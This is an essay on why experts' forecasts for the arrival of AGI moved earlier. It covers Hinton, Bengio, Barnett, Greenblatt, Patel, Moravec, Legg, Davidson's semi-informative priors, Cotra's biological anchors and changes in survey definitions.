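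Suppose a forecaster lists five abilities that machines lack and thinks each has a 90% chance of needing a new idea. The expected number of new ideas is 4.5, so if each takes ten years, the expected wait is 45 years. Then a larger version of an existing system turns out to have one of the five abilities. Removing that ability from the list lowers the expected number to 3.6 and the wait to 36 years. But if the forecaster was wrong about that ability, they may be wrong about the others for the same reason. If they now give each of the other four only a 50% chance of needing a new idea, the expected number falls to two and the wait to 20 years.

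A single result has moved the forecast date for AGI 25 years earlier. Nine of those years come from crossing one ability off the forecaster's list, and the other 16 come from doubts about abilities that the system still lacks.

In the 2010s few people thought that larger systems would supply the missing abilities. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, recalls in Burry, Clark and colleagues' *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* that in 2017 most people were betting on agents that learned from scratch by practising harder and harder tasks, such as games. This produced superhuman players but no general intelligence. Other researchers were training models to predict large collections of data, and they found scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the data and computing power used to train it. In a common form, the model's prediction error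 L falls as a power of the computing power C:

L = kC^(−a)

If a is 0.05, ten times as much computing power cuts the error by about 11%, whatever the model's original size. Anyone who trusted the formula could expect some of the progress toward AGI to come from spending more on computing power rather than from new ideas. But the formula doesn't specify which abilities a model will have at a given level of error, so someone could accept it and still doubt that a bigger model would learn to reason until they saw one do so.

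### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Shane Legg has said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio once thought his forecast of AGI by 2028 was crazy. Within months of ChatGPT's release, both announced that they expected AGI much sooner than they had before.

Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" (quoted in The Decoder, 2023). His new, tentative range was 5 to 20 years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. The size of the change is uncertain because he described it differently at different times. In a March 2023 CBS interview, quoted in Futurism's *It's not inconceivable*, he said his estimate had been 20 to 50 years and was now "20 years or less".

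Hinton's main reason was GPT-4. *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reports that he compared the technology behind ChatGPT, which has at most a trillion connections, with the human brain, which has about 100 trillion. GPT-4 nevertheless knew hundreds of times more than any one person, so he suspected that it had a better way of learning than the brain does, the opposite of what he had long believed. *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* (Brown) reports that he also thought such models were starting to reason with common sense. He pointed out that identical copies of a model can instantly share whatever one of them learns. That was just as true of computers in 2010, but GPT-4 made the argument more pressing.

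In Valence's late 2024 interview *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton said that in 2010 even enthusiasts for neural networks would not have believed in something like GPT-4 within 14 years. Their networks had disappointed them since the 1980s, he said, partly because of design mistakes but mainly because the networks were too small. If researchers had said then that a network would work with a million times more data, it would have sounded like "a pathetic excuse". Hinton has also expected progress too soon. In 2016 he predicted that radiologists would be unnecessary within five years, and he later admitted he was wrong by a factor of two or three.

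By April 2025 he thought AI had developed even faster than he expected, and he put superintelligence 4 to 19 years away. That range runs from 2029 to 2044, a year later at both ends than his 2023 estimate of 5 to 20 years, which ran from 2028 to 2043. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* nevertheless called the new estimate a significant acceleration. He also said there was a good chance of superintelligence within ten years, but nearly all of his revision had happened in 2023.

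Bengio's account follows the pattern of the missing ideas most closely. He wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away, but by the summer of 2023 he was 90% confident that it would take 5 to 20 years. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found incoherent answers, which suggested that it was still far from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two, he concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language. Some of his own papers had argued that reasoning needed ingredients that were still missing. Then GPT-4 made visible progress at reasoning, although Bengio thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data.

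Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* puts his earlier forecast at 20 to 100 years. In it, he agreed that fundamental pieces were still missing, and he did not conclude that scale would be enough. But ChatGPT's success had attracted billions of dollars to the search for those pieces, and he had himself spent over two years on a method that might help machines reason. He now expected fewer missing ideas, and expected each to take less time to find.

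Bengio's case is strong evidence for this view because argument alone had not changed his forecast. He read Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the dangers of superhuman AI before it was published and understood its reasoning, but he still thought the danger was far off. He changed his forecast only after using the new systems. The first reasoning models later surprised him again. In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he recalled that they had overcome barriers in reasoning and programming that he had expected to last many more years.

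### Barnett's lost bet

Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who later worked at Epoch AI, found it difficult in 2021 to see how AI could transform the world within 50 years. In April 2022, he and Besiroglu offered, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by the start of 2026. The milestones included a score above 90% on a test of mathematics problems, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could reliably unload a dishwasher.

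Barnett conceded in March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, and Tamay Besiroglu conceded that December, both more than two years before the deadline. Barnett later decided that the bet had been a bad one even for someone who expected AGI to take a long time. On one of the tests, random guessing would score 25%, and existing trends pointed to a score above the 80% the bet required, so part of what he learned was that he had chosen easy milestones.

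He had already revised his forecast by then. Barnett (2022), in *Updating my AI timelines*, gave a median of 2047 for transformative AI, which he defined as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% in a year, or something equally significant. His most likely single year was about 2035. He gave six reasons:

- Using ChatGPT and other language models had persuaded him that long chains of reasoning were not a major barrier for them.
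- He had built a forecasting model, and its median was 2037.
- He had thought more about how AI could speed up its own development.
- He had underestimated the gains from scaling, and how soon companies might spend $10 billion or more on training.
- Almost everyone else was moving to earlier dates.
- He now expected regulation to delay AI by 3 to 10 years, not 20.

Only the first and part of the fourth are about what AI systems had done. His changed view of regulation could by itself account for 10 to 17 years of the shift, which was at least 24 years when measured from 2021.

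Barnett described even the first reason as a correction of his own ignorance, and he did not think the model behind ChatGPT had major new capabilities. He had tried its predecessor, GPT-3, but had never been good at prompting it. Still, he told a commenter that ChatGPT had changed his mind more than almost anything else he had seen from a language model. Evidence can affect a forecast long after it becomes available, so the date of a revision is a poor guide to when the technology improved.

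### A disappointing year of fast progress

If new evidence drives forecasts, disappointing results should make people expect AGI later. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research came to expect it later after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives his estimates of the chance that AI could do all AI research without human help.

| Deadline | Estimate in January 2025 | Estimate after GPT-5 |
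|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| Start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

AI progress had sped up. By METR's measure, the length of the software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer term. But in January Greenblatt had thought it seriously possible that AI would be completing eight-hour tasks half the time by then, and it was not. Companies had trained much larger models and greatly expanded training on problems with checkable answers, but neither had produced a very large jump in ability. Progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but Greenblatt was disappointed because he had thought it might be faster still.

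Greenblatt expected the length of tasks AI could complete to double about every 170 days from then on. At that pace, AI would need another four years before it could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. To get there by the start of 2028, the length would have to double every 96 days, and he gave that about a 25% chance. Even then, he expected AI to take more than another year to replace research engineers, and longer to automate the rest of AI research.

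Many other forecasters moved to later dates in the second half of 2025, and the general mood may have influenced him. But he had described in advance what very fast progress would look like, so he could check whether it had happened. His estimate rose again in 2026, to slightly above where it had started.

METR's measure has had so much influence because it combines many abilities into one number that anyone can extrapolate. The length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months over the previous five years when Bengio, in his 2025 talk, used this trend to suggest that AI could reach human level at planning in five more years. Five years allows about 8.6 doublings, which would multiply the task length by about 380, for example from one hour to more than two months of a person's full-time work.

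Bengio cautioned that METR used only one family of tasks. In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk at CBMM, an MIT research centre, a lecturer called the trend compelling "if you believe in straight lines on log plots". People who doubt that the trend will continue in a straight line can accept all the measurements and still reject the date predicted from them.

### Patel and the proofs of 2026

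The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been one of the better-known skeptics of very early dates for AGI. The notes to a 2025 episode of the Limitless Podcast say he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought it plausible in 2027.

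A major reason forecasts changed was how fast AI had improved at mathematics. In 2023, as Patel recalled, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high school competition. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By early 2026 they were solving open problems posed by Paul Erdős, though some people suspected that these had merely been neglected. That autumn, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

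These results are harder to dismiss than a chatbot's essay, which may only seem intelligent. A computer can check a proof line by line, and nobody could have copied the answer to a problem that was still open. The results also count against a doubt Patel raised in about 2024, when he asked Dario Amodei why the broad knowledge in language models had not led them to make discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields. Two years later, models were making such discoveries in mathematics.

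The link between mathematics and the date of AGI is less obvious. In 2023 Patel asked the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether an AI that won Olympiad gold would simply be AGI, and Sanderson predicted that the gold medal would be just another benchmark. Patel opens *Grant Sanderson*, an interview from June 2026, by admitting that Sanderson was right.

So in November Patel argued instead that AI could automate AI research while still being bad at most jobs, and that the research would then produce AI that was good at them. AI was best at well-defined problems with checkable answers, and he thought AI research had more of these than most work. For example, a company can measure whether a new training method makes a model better at predicting text, even if it doesn't understand why. Patel cited METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks at twice the rate of a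 year earlier, probably mostly because of its own use of AI. He also cited Anthropic's estimate that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August.

Critics questioned the step from mathematics to AI research. One objected that choosing a measure of progress that AI cannot game is most of the difficulty in building AGI. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that researchers already had good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He conceded that GPT-6 was still narrow and could not do his video editor's job. His new date therefore depends on both the proofs and an argument about how AI research works, so someone could be impressed by the proofs but reject the argument and keep a later date.

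### Why the same results had such different effects

The main objection to this view is that everyone saw the same systems but changed their forecasts by very different amounts. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, Hinton and Bengio moved their dates by decades, the combined date in the ESPAI survey moved by 13 years, and one commenter on Barnett's post made no change. The evidence alone therefore cannot explain how far any of these dates moved.

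Defenders of this view reply that the people who moved least had already expected such results. The commenter on Barnett's post had a median between 2032 and 2042 before ChatGPT appeared. Barnett noticed that the people who weren't revising their dates mostly already expected AGI within 5 to 15 years. Legg's forecast has also barely changed. In the 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, Amodei told Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he had not foreseen how far ahead programming would get. He still held the hypothesis about scaling he wrote down in 2017.

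The reply makes mathematical sense. Suppose a result is eight times as likely if scale is enough to produce AGI as it is if AGI needs new ideas. Each person's odds that scale is enough are then multiplied by eight, which is called the Bayes factor.

| Chance that scale is enough, before the result | Odds before | Odds after | Chance after the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1:999 | 8:999 | 0.8% |
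| 10% | 1:9 | 8:9 | 47% |
| 90% | 9:1 | 72:1 | 99% |

All three people have responded correctly to the same evidence, but only the one who started at 10% has changed their mind by much. Amodei resembles the person who started at 90%, and Bengio resembles the one who started at 10%.

But the reply does not cover people like the one who started at 0.1%, who certainly hadn't expected the result and also hardly moved. Barnett named Robin Hanson, who had thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, as one of the few others who had not moved to an earlier date.

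Other forecasters have changed their timelines less because they think AI lacks different abilities. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a discussion between Barnett and his colleague Ege Erdil about when AI would make the American economy grow by more than 5% a year. Barnett's median was between 2035 and 2040, and Erdil's was about 20 years later. Erdil was waiting for AI to act independently, use common sense and handle routine physical tasks. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not demonstrate any of these abilities, which he thought were harder than mathematics or programming.

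Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo still disagreed after the proofs of 2026. In the debate that Patel published that November, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20%. Moving from Erdil's odds to Kokotajlo's would require evidence with a Bayes factor of more than four, and both men had already seen the same public results.

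## The view that starting assumptions explain most of the change

When people see the same results and still disagree by ten years about when AGI will arrive, much of the disagreement probably comes from their starting assumptions. Anyone who followed AI in 2010 knew that computing power was getting cheaper at a steady rate and that AI programs were still bad at most things people find easy. Those who thought human-level AI mainly needed enough computing power could extend the price trend to a date in the 2020s, while those who thought it mainly needed new ideas had no trend to extend and often guessed centuries. On this view, much of the later change in forecasts came from people in the second group coming to believe that computing power mattered most, an assumption that had been in print since before 2000.

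The Oxford attendees and the most-cited AI authors gave the same median year, 2050, so the polls support this view less than one might expect. The difference in assumptions is easier to see in individuals who published their reasoning.

### Reading a date off the price of computing

A hardware-based forecast dates human-level AI by when enough computing power will be affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec had been making such forecasts since the 1970s. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reached a date in three steps:

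1. Measure a part of the brain that engineers can imitate. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second.
2. Scale up to the whole brain. It is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it needs about 100 trillion instructions a second.
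3. Find out when that much computing power will cost about $1,000. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Moravec concluded that the hardware would arrive in the 2020s.

A rough check gives a similar date. In 1998 a typical AI program could use about 500 million instructions a second. It needed 200,000 times as many, or 17.6 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, that would take about 26 years, until 2024.

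Moravec chose $1,000 because he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when there were already so many people. As evidence for his brain estimate, he cited Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the brain's estimated power when playing chess, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain to the game. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the match is weak evidence for the estimate.

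Ray Kurzweil used the same method but put the brain's computing power at 10,000 trillion calculations a second, 100 times Moravec's estimate. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book on the Singularity, projected that this much computing power would cost $1,000 in about 2023, which was close to Moravec's date. Kurzweil said in *Merging of Mind and Machine*, published in Scientific American, that computing power was doubling every year. At that rate, a hundredfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by less than seven years. This makes hardware-based forecasts look robust, but only if computing power is the main limit on AI.

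Both men also needed a reason to think the software would be ready in time. Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he argued that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that models of the brain would follow closely. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he acknowledged that this part of his forecast was more controversial than his hardware forecast.

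Moravec's own dates changed considerably. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled thinking in 1974 that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he hoped that a supercomputer would be powerful enough in about twenty years, and by the mid-1980s that a $10,000 machine would be by 2020 or 2030. Over the same period his estimate of what the brain required rose from one trillion operations a second to ten trillion, and later to 100 trillion. The price of computing kept falling as he expected, but he was wrong about how much computing power AI needed and how much anyone would pay for it.

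### Judging by the state of the algorithms

John McCarthy, Moravec's doctoral adviser and one of the founders of AI, believed the opposite. He wrote in many essays that existing computers were already powerful enough for human-level AI. He thought the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins to make them. Nobody can predict such breakthroughs by extrapolating a trend. Moravec reported in 1998 that many longtime AI researchers scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within a few decades and thought a few centuries more believable.

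People who shared McCarthy's view took decades of slow progress as evidence that many ideas were still missing. Moravec replied that AI had hardly been tried, because researchers couldn't afford enough computing power. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program was still running at about a million instructions a second, roughly the brainpower of an insect.

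Robin Hanson, the economist who later asked AI researchers how far their fields had come, commented on Moravec's paper when it appeared. He said that Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from areas that many researchers had avoided because they needed fast computers. Most researchers, he said, had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew, and faster machines would not necessarily help with those. Moravec answered that McCarthy and others had made a giant mistake by trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought, because most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power.

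Hanson wrote that the paper made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about when AI would arrive. But from 2012, when he judged by how far each field had come, he put human-level AI at least a century away. The change of method moved the date by a century or more, without any disagreement about the price of computers.

### Shane Legg's forecast

Shane Legg kept almost the same date for AGI for a quarter of a century. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for the previous ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he tried to state the forecast more precisely, his most likely year was still about 2025, but his mean was 2028 because he gave some probability to the 2030s. His 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036.

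Legg began his argument with hardware. He plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years and expected them to reach about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. More power would still help, since researchers could test more ideas and use less efficient algorithms.

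He also gave reasons to expect the algorithms soon, so his forecast was based on more than a price trend. He had spent much of the year learning neuroscience, and thought the brain looked like a fairly sensible design for an AGI. One part learned from reward, much as some computer programs did, and leading experts told him they already had a good idea how this worked. The cortex was much harder to understand, but Legg guessed that within ten years, deep belief networks (an early form of deep learning) and similar methods would be powerful enough to do its job in an AGI.

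In *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, the pseudonymous blogger Al Fin quoted this at length and drew the opposite conclusion. Al Fin accepted that computers were rapidly becoming more powerful but believed that human intelligence was not algorithmic, so matching it would take new paradigms and probably more time than optimists thought. No evidence available to either side in 2009 could have settled the disagreement.

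On the last day of 2011 Legg left his forecast unchanged, assuming nothing as drastic as a nuclear war intervened. He now described it as a log-normal distribution, which rises quickly to its peak and then falls slowly, so its mean comes after its mode. But in an interview with Alexander Kruel he gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as his 10%, 50% and 90% years, and 2050 is well beyond the range he had published in 2009.

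Legg also made a nearer-term prediction, that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI", a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed. He expected it to solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019, separate systems had learned each of these skills, but apparently nobody had tried to combine them all. Some LessWrong readers later counted Gato, a system DeepMind presented in 2022, as fulfilling the prediction somewhat late. Legg had co-founded DeepMind, so he was partly predicting his own colleagues' work.

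In December 2025 Legg still gave a 50% chance by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. This forecast was for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years later. His date had hardly moved if "roughly human level" in 2009 meant minimal AGI, but it had slipped into the early 2030s if the phrase meant full AGI.

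Legg's record is good evidence that someone could reach today's forecast dates from assumptions available in 1999. It is weaker evidence that those assumptions were well founded, because many people made forecasts around then and a few were bound to look good later. And he could keep the same date as years passed without AGI only because the news about AI was encouraging.

### A forecast from almost no information

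In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to estimate how likely AGI was before considering how AI works or how good it has become. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began. Each year this person learns how much work and computing power has gone into AI, and that nobody has yet built AGI. Davidson called the resulting probabilities "semi-informative priors".

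The calculation treats each year as a trial that might produce AGI. The forecaster first chooses a first-trial probability, 1/X, which is the chance of success in the first year. After n years of failure, the chance for the following year falls to

1 / (X + n)

To find the chance of AGI at some point in the next m years, multiply together the chances of failing in each of them and subtract the result from one. Nearly everything in the multiplication cancels, leaving

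P = m / (X + n + m − 1)

Davidson's central choice for the first-trial probability was 1/300. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without success, and 16 remained until the end of 2036, the year in Holden Karnofsky's earlier claim. The chance of AGI by then is therefore 16 / (300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or about 4%.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20% |
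| 1/100 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% |

The top row is Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the probability of an event when all you know is how often it has happened. Davidson rejected it for AGI because it would have given the researchers of 1956 an even chance of success in their first year. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that it would also have given them a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson preferred a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, based on how long other ambitious technologies had taken.

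The formula above assumes one "virtual success", an imaginary past observation. Assuming more of them makes failures lower the estimate more slowly. Epoch AI gives the example of someone who starts with an estimate of 1/100 and sees 100 failures. With one virtual success the estimate falls to 1/200, but with ten it falls only to 1/110.

Within Davidson's preferred range of starting assumptions, two people who agree about everything that has happened since 1956 can differ by a factor of six in the probability they give to AGI by 2036. The long failure to build AGI does little to narrow that gap. Someone who started with a 1/300 chance of AGI in the first year of research would have given about a 5% chance to the first 16 years, and 64 years of failure lower the chance for the next 16 only to about 4%. Davidson concluded that anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have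 expected, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. This is a serious challenge to AI researchers who cited the field's history as a reason to expect AGI late.

Counting years doesn't account for how fast the field was growing. Davidson's central estimate rose to 8% when he counted growth in research effort instead, and to 15% when he counted growth in computing power. Combining all three methods and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100.

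These dates are very late by current standards. The median is after 2100, and even Davidson's high-end assumptions give only an 18% chance of AGI by 2036. Starting assumptions of this kind can explain why a person in 2010 shouldn't have dismissed AGI, but a forecaster can't get a median in the 2030s from them without also knowing something about how AI works or how well it is doing.

### Cotra's biological anchors

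Open Philanthropy asked another of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, for a forecast that did use such knowledge. Her 2020 report, which Scott Alexander summarises in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, became the best-known AI forecast of its time. It modernised Moravec's method and based its forecast on the cost of training an AI. Moravec had predicted AI's arrival using the cost of a computer that could run a mind. He expected large machines to do the training and pass the results on to cheap ones, but he left the cost of that training out of his forecast.

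In her model, transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year when

spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic progress ≥ operations required

Cotra projected three quantities forward from existing trends. The first two are spending, meaning what a developer will pay for its largest training run, and the number of operations a dollar buys. Multiplying them gives the computation available. The third is algorithmic progress, meaning how much less computation researchers need for the same result than they did in 2020.

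The right-hand side, the computation that training would have required with 2020 methods, was much harder to estimate. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, called "anchors". Some started from the computing power of a human brain and differed in how long the AI would have to work on a task, from seconds to years, before it could learn whether it had done well. Another was the total computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined the results to get about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

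Cotra's median therefore matched the Oxford median of 2011, though it was for a somewhat different milestone and had far more reasoning behind it. Someone who adopted hardware-based forecasting in 2020 and trusted her numbers would have arrived at a date no earlier than the one a typical existential-risk researcher gave in 2011.

### What Cotra changed in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She explained the change in unusual detail, so readers can sort her reasons into new assumptions and new data.

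| What changed | Effect on the date | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| AI that automates AI research would be transformative enough | Earlier | New assumption |
| Such AI may not need to learn new skills efficiently, so it could train on shorter tasks | Earlier | New assumption |
| A language model scaled up to about the size of a brain deserves its own anchor | Earlier | New assumption |
| More investment, and AI itself, could speed up research | Earlier | New assumption |
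| Deep learning had kept improving with scale | Slightly earlier | New data |
| AI had beaten forecasters' expectations on some tests | Earlier | New data |
| A dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had thought | Earlier | Corrected data |
| A model of a given size needs more training data than she had thought | Later | New data |

Cotra listed the changes towards earlier dates roughly in order of importance, with the four new assumptions first. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes her as saying that the changes came largely from thinking and talking with people rather than from events. She made them before ChatGPT was released. Her revision is a strong example of a careful forecaster moving a date by ten years mainly by changing premises.

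She calculated that going from 15% to 35% was equivalent to seeing evidence with a Bayes factor of about three. But this number combines the effects of her observations and her further thinking, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Her most important change also lowered the bar for transformative AI, so her forecast moved earlier partly because it was now for an easier event.

Cotra doubted her own motives. Most of her friends already expected early dates. For two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, though most economists and machine learning researchers would probably have called them too early. But a large revision would make her earlier judgment look worse, which gave her a reason to change her mind too slowly.

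### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that no such calculation could date AGI. He argued in 2021 that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. A forecaster can extend a graph of available computing power but knows very little about the other two, and not knowing either one is enough to make the forecast useless. He also argued that the brain's computing power is not a natural threshold, because people who really understood intelligence could build a mind with less, while people who didn't might need far more.

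Yudkowsky's main example was Moravec's 1988 book, which by his account projected that supercomputers would reach ten trillion operations a second by about 2010 and that strong AI would arrive at the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive.

If Yudkowsky was right, an AI researcher who ignored hardware-based forecasts in 2010 was ignoring an unsound argument. He expected AGI earlier than Cotra did, reasoning that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, someone would probably find better ones before then. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), he complained that Open Philanthropy had reached its dates by invalid reasoning, and that its beliefs about timelines had controlled funding and crowded out saner ones.

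### Which number was wrong

Scott Alexander returned to the argument in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. By then Cotra's median of about 2050 looked much too late, yet Alexander found that most of her model had held up. Companies had built giant data centres and the price of computation had fallen, both roughly as she had projected. Her serious error was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, a rate Epoch AI later estimated at 200%.

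Over ten years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by about 14, while growth of 200% a year (tripling annually) multiplies it by about 59,000. Alexander reports that John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also allowed for AI speeding up AI research. The median moved from 2043 with the old figures to 2030 with the new ones.

Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because the study covered a narrow problem that many researchers were working on. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. One reader of her 2022 update asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years, since newer data suggested it doubled every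 year. But even the original 16-month rate means that efficiency grew only 68% a year. Later research found much faster progress on the hardest problems, where there was more left to improve.

Cotra's 2020 forecast would have given a much earlier date from the same premises if she had used the right value for one measurable quantity. Her date was therefore late largely because she lacked data, which counts against the view that her premises made it late.

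Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had determined the answer in advance, and that if Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress had been higher, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander disagreed, because she had used the only suitable study at the time and nearly everything else in the model had turned out to be right. The commenter replied that Cotra had found several other ways to reach an earlier date in her 2022 revision, so she must have had room for choice in 2020. The reply is fair, though nobody can show what she would have done with different data.

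Alexander thought Yudkowsky had been right to expect AGI before the 2050s but saw no sign of the new paradigm Yudkowsky had predicted. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that reasoning models are exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. One commenter replied that making a model think for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it does little to change the long-run trend.

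The same critic also objects to Cotra's use of averages. Averaging helps when several estimates of one quantity contain random errors, but not when some are irrelevant to the question. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor came from nematode worms. Alexander had replied that the extreme anchors cancelled out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changed the date. The critic thinks a method's absurd estimates are a reason to distrust its sensible-looking ones too.

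A reader named David Schneider-Joseph found a related weakness, which Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. To estimate how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain, Cotra had compared other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so the estimate contained almost no information about the state of AI in 2020, which it was supposed to describe.

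### When evidence vindicates an assumption

Moravec published his argument in 1998, so the argument alone can't explain why so many people moved to earlier dates between 2020 and 2023. They most likely adopted its assumption because AI systems had started to provide evidence for it. When GPT-4 changed Yoshua Bengio's mind about what reasoning needed, for example, he was adopting an old premise in response to new evidence.

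Cotra's revision is harder to explain by events, because she said they played a fairly small part. But she made it in 2022, when language models could already write simple programs, and her new assumptions relied heavily on models that would speed up AI research by writing code. A forecaster in 2010 would have had to imagine those models. Legg did imagine systems that learned nearly everything they could do, but he had little evidence to offer anyone who doubted him.

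The evidence also supports only part of Moravec's view. He was right that AI would improve greatly with more computing power. But he expected this to happen only once $1,000 machines were powerful enough, because he thought nobody would spend $20 million on imitating a person. Investors have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres.

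## The view that who is asked, and what is asked, explains much of the change

The AGI date forecast in a survey can change even if no new evidence or assumptions have changed anyone's beliefs. This can happen if the organisers change the question, different people answer it, or people become more willing to say what they already thought.

A change in the surveys probably made AGI seem further away in 2016. Zhang and colleagues found 19 surveys, going back to 1972, of when human-level AI would arrive. Most gave combined dates between 2035 and 2050, but from 2016 the usual range was 2040 to 2070. A loss of confidence among experts would be surprising in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The first ESPAI, held that same year, reached a broader group than most earlier polls and used a stricter definition of human-level AI. Those two changes could account for the whole shift.

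### Different milestones under similar names

| Survey | What AI must be able to do | Physical work counts? | Must cost less than people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | Pass the Turing test | No | No |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | Replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | No | No |
| Most-cited authors and others, 2012–13 | Do most professions at least as well as a typical human | Yes | No |
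| ESPAI, 2016–2024 | Do every task better than human workers | Yes | Yes |
| Machine learning authors, 2019 | Do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | Yes | No |
| LEAP, 2026 | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job | No | No, but it may cost at most five times as much |
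| Existential security summit, 2026 | Do over 90% of the jobs of 2025 better than people | Yes | Yes |

Some of these definitions are also vague. Müller and Bostrom admitted that they should have explained whether "most professions" meant most existing job titles or the jobs that most people do. One expert replied that they could not tell what a "typical human" was.

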